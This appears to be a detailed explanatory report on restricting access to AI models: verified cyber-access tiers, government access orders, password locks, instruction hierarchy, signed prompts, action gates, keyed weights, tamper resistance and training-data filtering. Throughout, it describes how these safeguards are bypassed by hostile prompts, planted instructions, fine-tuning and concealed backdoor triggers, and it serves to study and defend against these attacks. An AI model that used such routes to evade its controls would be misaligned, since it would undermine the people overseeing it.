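OpenAI controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations, in which applicants formally vouch for what they will do. Since 1 September it has required individual Daybreak users to sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password alone isn't enough. Reviewers also consider the intended work and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access.

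OpenAI has become stricter as its models have improved. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models, where users need Daybreak Red for that. Only organisations can apply for Red, and they need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. Even after approval, an administrator must enable the looser safeguards, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user must also switch them on. Leaving them off by default makes sense for a housing office too, because a clerk who needs a permissive model for one unusual letter has no reason to use it for the other fifty.

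### Anthropic's tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It withheld the model from everyone else because it still had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output.

On 6 October Anthropic opened a much wider route to access. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that safeguards on the company's public models block most cybersecurity work, and that approved professionals get "reduced blocking classifiers". All three tiers include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but a user's tier determines how much the safeguards let through. Anthropic therefore varies the screening, whereas Daybreak Red supplies a separately trained model. The table is based on *Cyber Verification Program*,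 Anthropic's guide for applicants.

| Tier | Work it is for | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a system | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 |

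The checks get stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs outside proof of its work, such as an accreditation or public credit for a flaw it reported. The organisation must attest that it runs background checks and uses logins that a fake website can't capture. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

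Some uses stay off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology safeguards apply unchanged to verified testers.

Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. When automated systems flag a request, Anthropic's staff review it by default. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can use the programme without agreeing to retention. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, can't yet support the human review, so the programme is open there only to those organisations.

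Both companies restrict what members may pass on. If the clerk ran a public letter-writing page through her verified account, the agent could use her access without applying for his own. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for work done for customers. It accepts services in which a member's staff run the model and hand over finished work, but doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use, with a partner programme for companies that serve others. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* names IBM and Cisco among the companies that can build the models into security products. OpenAI then depends on each partner to judge its own customers.

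### When the government chooses the customers

In June 2026, before either company introduced its present tiers, the US government took a direct part in deciding who could use new models.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released days earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers would now need to consider how to check users' nationality.

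The order gave no specific reason. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration, which found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

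Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), the Trump administration had to approve each customer. OpenAI described this more mildly as a limited preview, at the government's request, for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer of the two.

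One argument for involving a government is that it may know of threats that a company can't see. TechSpot reports that the administration wanted its intelligence agencies to identify such threats before hostile users got hold of the new models. Another is that a company has a commercial interest in granting access. But outsiders couldn't tell how officials chose the 20 customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

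Nationality is also a crude test of trustworthiness. In the housing office, it would shut out a clerk with a foreign passport but admit a dishonest agent born locally. And if access depends on officials' favour, officials can use it to reward friends. Ball and Hackemann fear something similar from governments that control what models may write.

The restrictions were short-lived. OpenAI now includes GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary paid plans, and Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 among its generally available models. The government still has a role in Specialized Access, where it helps review applicants for one tier but doesn't control access to the model as a whole. Anthropic has also published some of the grounds on which it may reject organisations, so applicants have more information than rivals of the 20 customers had in June.

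### How the checks can fail

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but somebody else may be using it. In the example of the 1,000 letter writers, suppose thieves take over 1% of the 855 honest accounts. That adds about 9 dishonest users to the 5 who got past the check, so most of the misuse would come through accounts the service had correctly approved.

This is why both companies pay so much attention to logins. Hardware keys make a stolen password much less useful. Anthropic has a similar concern about API keys, which let a program use an account without a person signing in. Under Defense Access these keys expire within seven days, and from 15 December the company won't accept them in that tier. The caps on user numbers discourage sharing, because an organisation that exceeds its cap in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back within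 the limit. None of these measures prevents a colleague from using a computer that has been left unlocked.

A dishonest person can also pass the check under his own name. If he has a real job and a clean record, nothing in his application will reveal him as dishonest, and he may not form a bad plan until later. Providers rely on monitoring to catch him. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Monitoring should catch an unusual request more easily than one that looks like the user's normal work.

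Verification still puts a dishonest user at a disadvantage to an honest one with the same access, because his name is attached to what he does. The clerk loses some privacy by showing her passport but has little to fear from a record of her letters, while the agent could lose his account and perhaps his business. This disadvantage depends on somebody noticing the misuse and acting on it. Verification also does little against a thief, whose activity appears under the victim's name.

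The checks subject honest users to refusals, delays and exclusion. Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns that even after it approves a member, its safeguards may block work that the member's tier allows. The company aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers, so a good firm less than a year old has to wait.

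Some grounds for exclusion have little to do with the applicant's own conduct. In an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said that it considers whether local law could force an organisation to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but a hospital's security team can't change the country it works in, and people attacking the hospital may be able to use another model.

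The loss from excluding a defender could be large. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. This is good evidence that access helps the people who get it, but it doesn't measure how much the checks hold back attackers, which would require knowing what the excluded people would have done.

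Providers still need classifiers after an identity check, both for programme members and for the much larger public outside the programmes. Classifiers block some legitimate requests and let some harmful ones through, and moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. Many users complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked too much, yet the company suspects that no provider can currently make safeguards that nobody gets round. It tries to make any successful method either narrow or very expensive to find, and keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can spot and stop what gets through. The expense hinders weak adversaries most, but only until somebody with more money finds a method and shares it.

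Prompt filters also have a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. Time-lock puzzles are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. A provider runs its filter on every request, so a filter that needs as much computation as the model would be impractical. The paper acknowledges that the models in its proof may behave in contrived ways, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that today's classifiers are bad. The theorem also covers only filters that read prompts. A passport check uses information from outside the prompt, which is a reason to use both.

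Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how often its checks admit dishonest applicants or reject honest ones. The 90% and 10% in the example are therefore illustrative, and nobody outside the companies can say how large an advantage verification gives defenders.

Even an identity check that made no mistakes would not show what a person intends to do with the model. The letting agent has a passport, a registered business and a real need to write to tenants. He could describe his work truthfully, pass every check and then ask for a long, formal letter with the background first. Both companies ask applicants what they intend to do, but the applicants supply the answers.

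Anthropic comes closest to checking a user's purpose when it requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system has approved each test in advance. The organisation that a test could harm can then refuse it. This works in security because a system usually has an identifiable owner who can give permission. The agent's tenants have no similar say over whether he should be allowed to send them a confusing letter.

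## Secret keys and signed instructions

A provider can also grant access to people who hold a secret, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Developers have tried putting such secrets in the prompt, in software outside the model and in the weights. The location determines what checks the secret, and so how hard the check is to bypass.

### Passwords in the prompt

Developers fine-tune a *password-locked* model to behave differently when the prompt contains a certain string, the password. The training data pairs requests that include the password with good answers, and all other requests with refusals or poor answers.

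Suo (2024), in *Signed-Prompt*, used an early version of this idea to protect single commands. For example, an assistant that reads email may come across a message telling it to delete files. Suo replaced "delete" in the user's requests with a nonsense word, "toeowx", and set up the assistant to issue the real deletion command only when it read that word. None of the plain deletion requests from outsiders worked, but a fine-tuned version of the assistant failed on about a quarter of genuine requests in one group of tests. Despite the method's name, the nonsense word is a password rather than a digital signature, so anyone who learns it can use it.

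A password-locked model also lacks the step in login software that compares the typed password with a stored one and rejects any mismatch. The model processes the password like any other tokens, which change its activations and therefore its output probabilities. Suppose the housing office trains a model to write plain letters after the words "blue heron" and long-winded ones otherwise. In tests, it might write plainly 99% of the time with the password and 1% of the time without it. But the training never covered "grey heron" or a request in Welsh, and either might produce plain letters 30% of the time.

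An attacker without the key would have to solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a practical amount of time to pass a cryptographic check. A learned rule is easier to get past, because the attacker only needs an input, or some further training, that the developer didn't anticipate.

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, built a password lock to compare with their own method. When they locked mathematics in a 7B model, its accuracy on mathematics without the password fell to zero. When they also locked database queries, that accuracy rose to 35%, close to the 40% the model scored before any locking. They think the likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on one task damages what it learned from another. Hostile prompts got past the password lock between 12% and 97% of the time, depending on the model, the locked ability and the type of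 attack. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, report that a little fine-tuning recovered locked abilities in earlier work.

### Permissions and priorities that a model learns

In *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), users don't type a password. The provider's software writes each user's permissions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's own text. The researchers trained models to write a short record before every answer:

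1. which permission the question, document or tool requires
2. which permissions the user has
3. whether they match

The model then answers or refuses. If the clerk has permission for tenants' letters but asks about staff salaries, the record should end with a mismatch. The training examples covered users with the right permission, the wrong permission and no permission.

On questions about sensitive subjects, users with the wrong permission got past SudoLM, an earlier method that also trains the model to respect permissions, 79% to 100% of the time without any special effort. They got past Chain-of-Authorization at most 0.14% of the time. The smallest model did worse with users who had no permission, letting through 6.5% of their ordinary requests and up to 9.1% of hostile ones. Chain-of-Authorization also reduced accuracy for authorised users. One model scored about 10 percentage points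 lower on a broad knowledge test than it did with ordinary fine-tuning, though hardly any lower on phone commands.

Li and colleagues also inserted false entries into the records of users who did have permission. An error at any stage raised the refusal rate from 0% to 100%. The model therefore bases its answer on the record, even when the record is wrong. The method needs other software to supply the right permissions, and a low failure rate in tests doesn't guarantee that the model will always follow them.

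*Instruction priority*, also called the instruction hierarchy, ranks text by its source. The system prompt outranks the user's message, and both outrank documents the model reads. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,192 exercises, half of which contained conflicting instructions. In one exercise, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted passages and the user asks for no special formatting. A program can count the highlights, so it can reward the model for following the system prompt without a person judging the answer.

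The table shows scores on a separate test of conflicting instructions. The reminder is a line in the system prompt telling the model to think about the ranking.

| Model | With reasoning | Reminder added | Reminder and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
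| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

The reminder produced nearly all of the improvement in the largest model, while training produced most of it in the others. Even the best-scoring model still fails on some conflicts, which a persistent adversary could find.

Instruction priority helps whoever writes the system prompt. If the clerk writes it, her instructions outrank anything the agent hides in a document. But the agent might rent the same model and build a chatbot for his tenants. His system prompt could tell it to put deadlines in the fourth paragraph, and instruction-priority training would make it more likely to keep doing so even when a tenant asks to see the deadline first.

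### Signatures and action gates

A *digital signature* lets software check who approved a message and whether anyone has changed it since. A signature scheme has three procedures:

`KeyGen → (private key, public key)`
`Sign(private key, message) → signature`
`Verify(public key, message, signature) → yes or no`

The clerk keeps her private key secret and gives out the public one. A scheme is *unforgeable* if an attacker who has the public key, and can get signatures on as many other messages as he likes, has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. "Negligible" here means that as the keys get longer, the chance shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of their length.

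Language models are poorly suited to exact computations of this kind, so ordinary software has to verify the signatures. In *Prompt Fencing*, Peh (2025) puts each part of a prompt inside a signed label that gives its source and marks it as trusted or untrusted. A gateway rejects any prompt with an invalid signature before the model sees it, so an attacker can't put a forged "trusted" label on his own text. But the defense still depends on the model treating untrusted text differently, which the gateway can't enforce. In 300 attempts on two commercial models, planted instructions succeeded 260 times without the labels and never with them. Peh regards this as preliminary evidence, since the tests covered only two types of attack and only the models' instructions explained the labels to them.

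An *action gate* avoids this dependence by checking what the model tries to do. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, July 2026) puts one between a model and its tools, such as email and payment systems. In the housing office it would work roughly like this:

1. The clerk lists the steps of a job: fetch a tenant's record, draft a letter, send it to the address on record. Each step names a tool and limits what the model may enter into it.
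2. Her software computes a *hash* of the last step, a short fingerprint that in practice no other text will match. It attaches this to the step before, hashes the result, and works back to the start.
3. She signs the first fingerprint together with the number of steps. Her one signature now covers the whole list and its order.
4. When the job runs, the gate verifies her signature. It then checks the next step against its fingerprint and releases only that step.
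5. The model proposes an action. The gate carries it out if it fits the released step and blocks it if it doesn't.

Suppose the agent has hidden instructions in one of the documents that the model reads.

| What the model proposes | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| Send the letter to the tenant's address on record | Allows it |
| Send the letter to the agent | Blocks it, because the address doesn't match |
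| Send a letter before drafting it | Blocks it, because the gate hasn't released that step |
| Send the tenant a letter with the deadline in the fourth paragraph | Allows it, unless the clerk's list restricts the wording |

Weng and colleagues proved a theorem about such gates. For any action a that an attacker with realistic computing power can get the model to propose,

`Pr[the gate allows a, and a is outside the signed steps] ≤ negl(λ)`

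where λ measures the strength of the cryptography and negl(λ) is a negligible probability. The proof considers the attacker's options. He could forge the clerk's signature, but the scheme is unforgeable. He could change, add or remove a step, but then he would need two different texts with the same hash, which a secure hash function makes infeasible to find. Or he could write instructions in a document. These may change what the model proposes, but the gate takes its permissions only from the signed list.

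The theorem covers unauthorised actions, regardless of the model's reasoning or text. In one experiment, Llama3-8B attempted to call the attacker's chosen tool in 76% of cases, and the gate blocked every call. On a standard benchmark, the gate cut the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek-Chat from 69.4% to zero, but 8.3% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded. In those cases, the attacker only wanted the model to mention a particular hotel, and the gate doesn't check text.

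The proof also assumes that the clerk's private key stays secret, that the gate works correctly, and that it never treats outside text as part of the signed list. Careless limits remain a risk, because a clerk who allows any address has authorised sending a letter to the agent.

The gate makes the model less useful. On 30 simulated office tasks with no attack, the average utility score fell from 49.0% to 40.5%. When the researchers planted hostile instructions, the model followed them in 6 of the 30 tasks without the gate and in none with it. The gate also works only when someone can write down the permitted steps beforehand, as with routine letters. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended work such as free-form research and programming.

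Models often break a job into smaller instructions of their own, and these also need limits. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, sign every instruction along with a record of the one it came from. A new instruction inherits permissions by a simple rule:

`allowed = parent's allowed ∩ newly requested`
`denied = parent's denied ∪ newly denied`

If the clerk's instruction allows letters and addresses, and the model derives one that asks for letters and rent records, the derived instruction gets only letters. Permissions can't grow along the chain, because the overlap of two sets is never larger than either set. The agent's hidden text could still lead the model to derive a bad instruction, but not one with more permissions than the clerk gave. Rajagopalan and Rao report catching every attack in their tests with no false alarms. Rajagopalan's company makes the platform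 on which they built the system, so that result deserves some caution. The proof that permissions can't grow doesn't depend on those tests.

### A key that rearranges the weights

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models in use, finds that fine-tuning a model removes its internal safeguards but can leave controls on the surrounding platform in place. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the platform or its controls.

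El Feghali and colleagues have tried to make a key work on downloaded weights. In a *Tiered Language Model*, everyone gets the same file, and running it unchanged gives the public version. Someone with the key can swap certain weights with each other before running it, which gives a keyed version with extra abilities. The key lists the positions to swap and contains no weights.

A toy model shows how swapping can change behaviour. Suppose the logit of "use" minus the logit of "utilise" is

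`gap = 3 × first weight + 1 × second weight`

and the file stores the weights −1 and 2. As published, the gap is −1 and the model chooses "use" 27% of the time. With the two weights swapped, the gap is 5 and it chooses "use" 99% of the time.

In the real models, the key swaps attention heads and individual neurons with others in different layers, affecting about 5% of the parameters. Doing this to a finished model ruins much of what it has learned, so a developer has to plan for the key before pretraining. When the researchers randomly swapped 5% of the parameters of Qwen-3-8B, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%.

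The researchers trained two models, with 180 million and 650 million parameters. In the first stage, *joint pretraining*, each model learned to predict English web text in both arrangements. The keyed version's errors adjusted all the weights, while the public version's errors adjusted only the 95% that were not swappable. This trained the public version to rely on that 95%.

In the second stage, the researchers froze the 95% and trained the swappable weights on private data in the keyed arrangement. They minimised

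`keyed version's error on private data + β × KL(public version before ‖ public version now)`

The second term penalises changes in the public version's predictions, just as guided decoding penalises drift. The researchers set β to 0.1.

They tested three abilities as harmless stand-ins for sensitive ones, which models this small can't acquire.

| Private training | Model | Keyed version | Public version |
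|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens of Spanish | 650M | Predicted Spanish better and better, with English stable | No gain in Spanish and no loss in English |
| Examples of following instructions | 650M | Win rate, as judged by another model, rose from about 50% to over 85% | Win rate of about 15% |
| 400 invented biographies | 180M | Recalled all the facts | Recalled none |

Each biography gave a fictional person's age, profession, hobby and salary, so the researchers could check answers exactly. In another experiment, they gave the 180M model three keys, which added German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. Each higher tier kept the languages of the tiers below it. The public version's performance on English barely changed.

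Training both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining. Training the keyed one only at every twentieth step adds about 5%, and the keyed version was still nearly as good. The public version of the 180M model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same level.

### How well the weight key held up

The researchers used the biographies to test what someone with part of the key could recover. They applied random portions of the key in steps of 5%, with 100 random draws at each step. Recall stayed near zero until they had applied more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply.

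There are also far too many possible keys to try them all. If a model has N swappable positions and the key makes k swaps, the number of possible keys is

`N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2^k × k!)`

With 6 positions and 2 swaps, there are 45 combinations. Real models have many thousands of positions. But a huge number of combinations doesn't make a lock secure if a partly correct guess shows progress. Recall is a fairly coarse measure, and the hidden abilities may start to return before the model can produce a complete fact.

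In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies to see whether it would reveal the rest. It learned that half but recalled nothing from the other, even after 100 passes through the data. A model with no earlier training on the biographies did the same. The test favours the key because the facts are unrelated, so one person's hobby gives no clue to another's salary. Parts of a language are connected, so training on some Spanish might bring out more of the keyed version's Spanish.

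All the models learned the first half equally fast, which points to a limit of the method. The key hides what the developer added, but it doesn't stop someone with their own data from teaching the public version the same thing. Preventing that would require tamper resistance, a separate property.

El Feghali and colleagues also found that private training leaves traces in the weights. These partly reveal which positions the key affects, but not how it pairs them. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger attack might exploit these traces. They tested only three kinds of attack, and their largest model was tiny by current standards. Their experimental results for the weight key are promising, but they offer no cryptographic proof, while the action gate is supported by a theorem.

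### Adapters that refuse

Locket, by He and colleagues, is for companies that want to sell individual abilities, such as mathematics or summarising. It uses no secret. The provider keeps the weights and identifies customers when they log in. For each ability a customer hasn't paid for, the provider's software attaches an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights that makes the model refuse requests of that kind.

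At first, attaching several adapters at once made the model refuse everything, answering "Sorry, sorry" to any prompt. The researchers fixed this by limiting the adapters' combined strength in each layer, defined as the most they can stretch an activation together. Suppose two adapters have strengths of 2 and 3 and a combined strength of 5. If the limit is 0.8 times the larger strength, or 2.4, the software multiplies the combination by 0.48.

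In tests, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored zero on the locked abilities and lost at most 7 percentage points on the others. Hostile prompts succeeded at most 5% of the time. Attaching an adapter at login takes about a second. An adapter removes abilities from unauthorised users, whereas a key for a Tiered Language Model adds them for authorised users.

| Method | What an authorised user has | What does the checking | With a downloaded copy |
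|---|---|---|---|
| Password lock | A piece of text | A rule the model learned | Further training can remove the rule |
| Chain-of-Authorization | Permissions set by the provider | The provider's records, then a learned rule | The user can write his own permissions |
| Action gate | A private signing key | Software outside the model | The user can leave out the gate |
| Locket | An account | The provider's login | The user can leave off the adapters |
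| Tiered Language Model | A list of swaps | Nothing; wrong swaps don't bring out the ability | The user still needs the key, on the evidence so far |

### Who ends up with the key

Signing keys distinguish people who hold them from people who don't, regardless of what the holders intend. If the agent takes a job at the housing office and receives a key, he can sign a list of steps that puts every deadline in the fourth paragraph of its letter. The gate will enforce his list as strictly as it enforced the clerk's. It will also block a colleague who tries to correct the letters by slipping instructions into the model's documents. Keys favour well-meaning users only to the extent that whoever issues them chooses the holders well, so this approach has the same difficulties as identity-based access.

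A signature does leave evidence, because Weng and colleagues' method logs each step, so the office could later show whose key approved the misleading letters. A Tiered Language Model leaves no such record, because the agent can apply the key to his own copy of the model.

Every method that uses a secret is vulnerable to theft and careless holders. A password is easy to pass on, and a weight key isn't much harder. In its most compact form, the key for the 180M model takes up about 6 kilobytes, and one for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 270 kilobytes. El Feghali and colleagues count this small size as an advantage because it makes keys easy to distribute, but it also makes them easy to leak. Everyone in a tier needs the same list of swaps, so a leaked key wouldn't identify the person who leaked it. The developer also couldn't cancel the key for copies of the model that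 people have already downloaded.

Peh recommends that organisations replace signing keys in everyday use every 30 to 90 days, and use different keys for different levels of trust so that one theft does less damage. In the housing office, someone who stole the key for routine letters couldn't use it to approve payments. Locket has no key to steal, but someone could still take over or borrow a paying customer's account.

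The developer who makes the lock may also be dishonest. He and colleagues describe password locks as an application of *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a trigger appears in its prompt. The training is much the same whether the developer announces the trigger or conceals it. A company could sell the housing office a model that writes plain letters in every test, and privately tell the agent which phrase causes it to make the deadline hard to find.

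A secret arrangement of the weights could serve the same purpose. El Feghali and colleagues say the closest forerunner of their work is TrojanNet, a 2020 method that hid a secret image-processing network inside an ordinary one by rearranging its weights. Their own method is meant for openly announced tiers of access, but it uses the same main technique. The better the public version conceals the keyed abilities, the less an outside tester can learn about them by running it. Private training leaves traces in the weights, which make the lock weaker but might help an auditor detect a hidden arrangement. A developer could give the auditor the key, but a dishonest one could hand over one key and conceal another, and El Feghali and colleagues offer no way to show that a second key doesn't exist.

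## Open weights that resist redirection

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the clerk and the letting agent both have every steering channel, and either can run the model without the logins, gates and filters that surrounded it. The developer also can't take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025 that had made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights.

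Keyed weights might preserve an advantage for whoever holds the secret key, but most open models have no such key. Refusal training makes some aims harder to reach, but only until someone who downloads the model trains the refusals away. The effort needed to change the model and the gaps in its knowledge can still give a weak supervisor an advantage over a weak adversary. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at most increase the effort this takes.

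### Training a safeguard to survive

*Tamper resistance* is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive further training or editing of its weights. Developers can make it a training goal. Suppose an association of housing offices wants to publish a letter-writing model that keeps the deadline in the first line even after someone trains it to do otherwise. It could simulate the tampering:

1. Copy the model and train the copy for a few steps on letters that bury the deadline.
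2. Measure how often the copy still puts the deadline first.
3. Adjust the original so that the next copy will keep the habit better.
4. Train the original on ordinary letters as well, so that it stays useful.
5. Repeat.

The association is then minimising a sum of two terms:

`loss on ordinary work + λ × loss of the safeguard after simulated further training`

The number λ sets how much usefulness the association will give up for resistance. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large λ may produce a model that is hard to change but writes poor letters. The simulation covers only the kinds of tampering that the association chose, and the agent may choose another. Casper and colleagues note that papers often report that such methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

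*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) made these tests easier to compare. It subjected 21 open-weight models, five with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings tried for each combination. One score, from 0 to 1, measured how fully and convincingly a model complied with harmful requests. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test showed whether the model was still useful. The benchmark counted only tampering that left a model with at least 90% of its original accuracy, because a badly damaged model may agree to everything but know very little. Without that limit, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

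Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. TAR, a defence that trains a model to resist simulated tampering, lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12. But before tampering, the model with TAR scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the same model without it.

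The researchers also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of tests. Some did better against much weaker tampering. With carefully chosen settings, one defence cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore still stop half-hearted attempts and accidents. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the harmfulness scores, so accidents do happen.

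### Knowledge the model never had

All of these defences try to make a model refuse, but the model still has the knowledge it is refusing to share. *Pretraining data filtering* removes a subject from the training text so that the model doesn't learn it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology related to biological weapons, using harmless public test questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

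Their filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist and kept those with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then checked the rest and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped the classifier and dropped everything the blocklist flagged, about 8% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final phase. For the "weak filter" model, they used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share dropped there to about 5%. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same amount.

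The filtered models did no better than chance on the hazardous-biology questions when they had to rate each possible answer separately. When they could compare the answers, they still scored lower than the unfiltered model. But *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to scramble a model's activations when a forbidden subject comes up, lowered scores further. Multiple-choice scores are an imperfect measure of knowledge, since always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They found no clear loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

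The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. They also did not regain the missing knowledge after training on unrelated Wikipedia articles, which quickly eroded circuit breaking. An honest housing office could therefore fine-tune a filtered model on its own letters without accidentally restoring that knowledge.

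Filtered models could still use information that someone put in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when given the abstract. Similarly, a model that had never read about tenancy deposits could explain the rules once the clerk or the agent pasted in a leaflet. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, so it complemented filtering, but no combination of defences withstood every test. The researchers add that a person who can find the right text could also read it without a model.

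They also tried training models on false documents about the subject, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores.

Filtering training text seems to work better for removing facts than habits. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text could leave a model less robust to some attempts to bring out bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training text, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular documents. The agent's aim is closer to a habit. Even if a developer removed every letter with a buried deadline, the model could still put paragraphs in any order, including one that buries a deadline.

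### Filtering since Deep Ignorance

Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that filtering removes knowledge, but they disagree about how long the effect lasts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents and aimed to keep knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

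*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training against the removed text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The first three columns give the increase in loss on exam questions compared with an unfiltered model, so a higher number means less knowledge. The last column gives how much medical text a model needed to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

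| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

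Suppression raised the amount of text needed for recovery about 20-fold over document filtering alone, compared with only 3-fold for their smallest model. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model read in pretraining. These figures aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the models were smaller and the two teams measured recovery differently.

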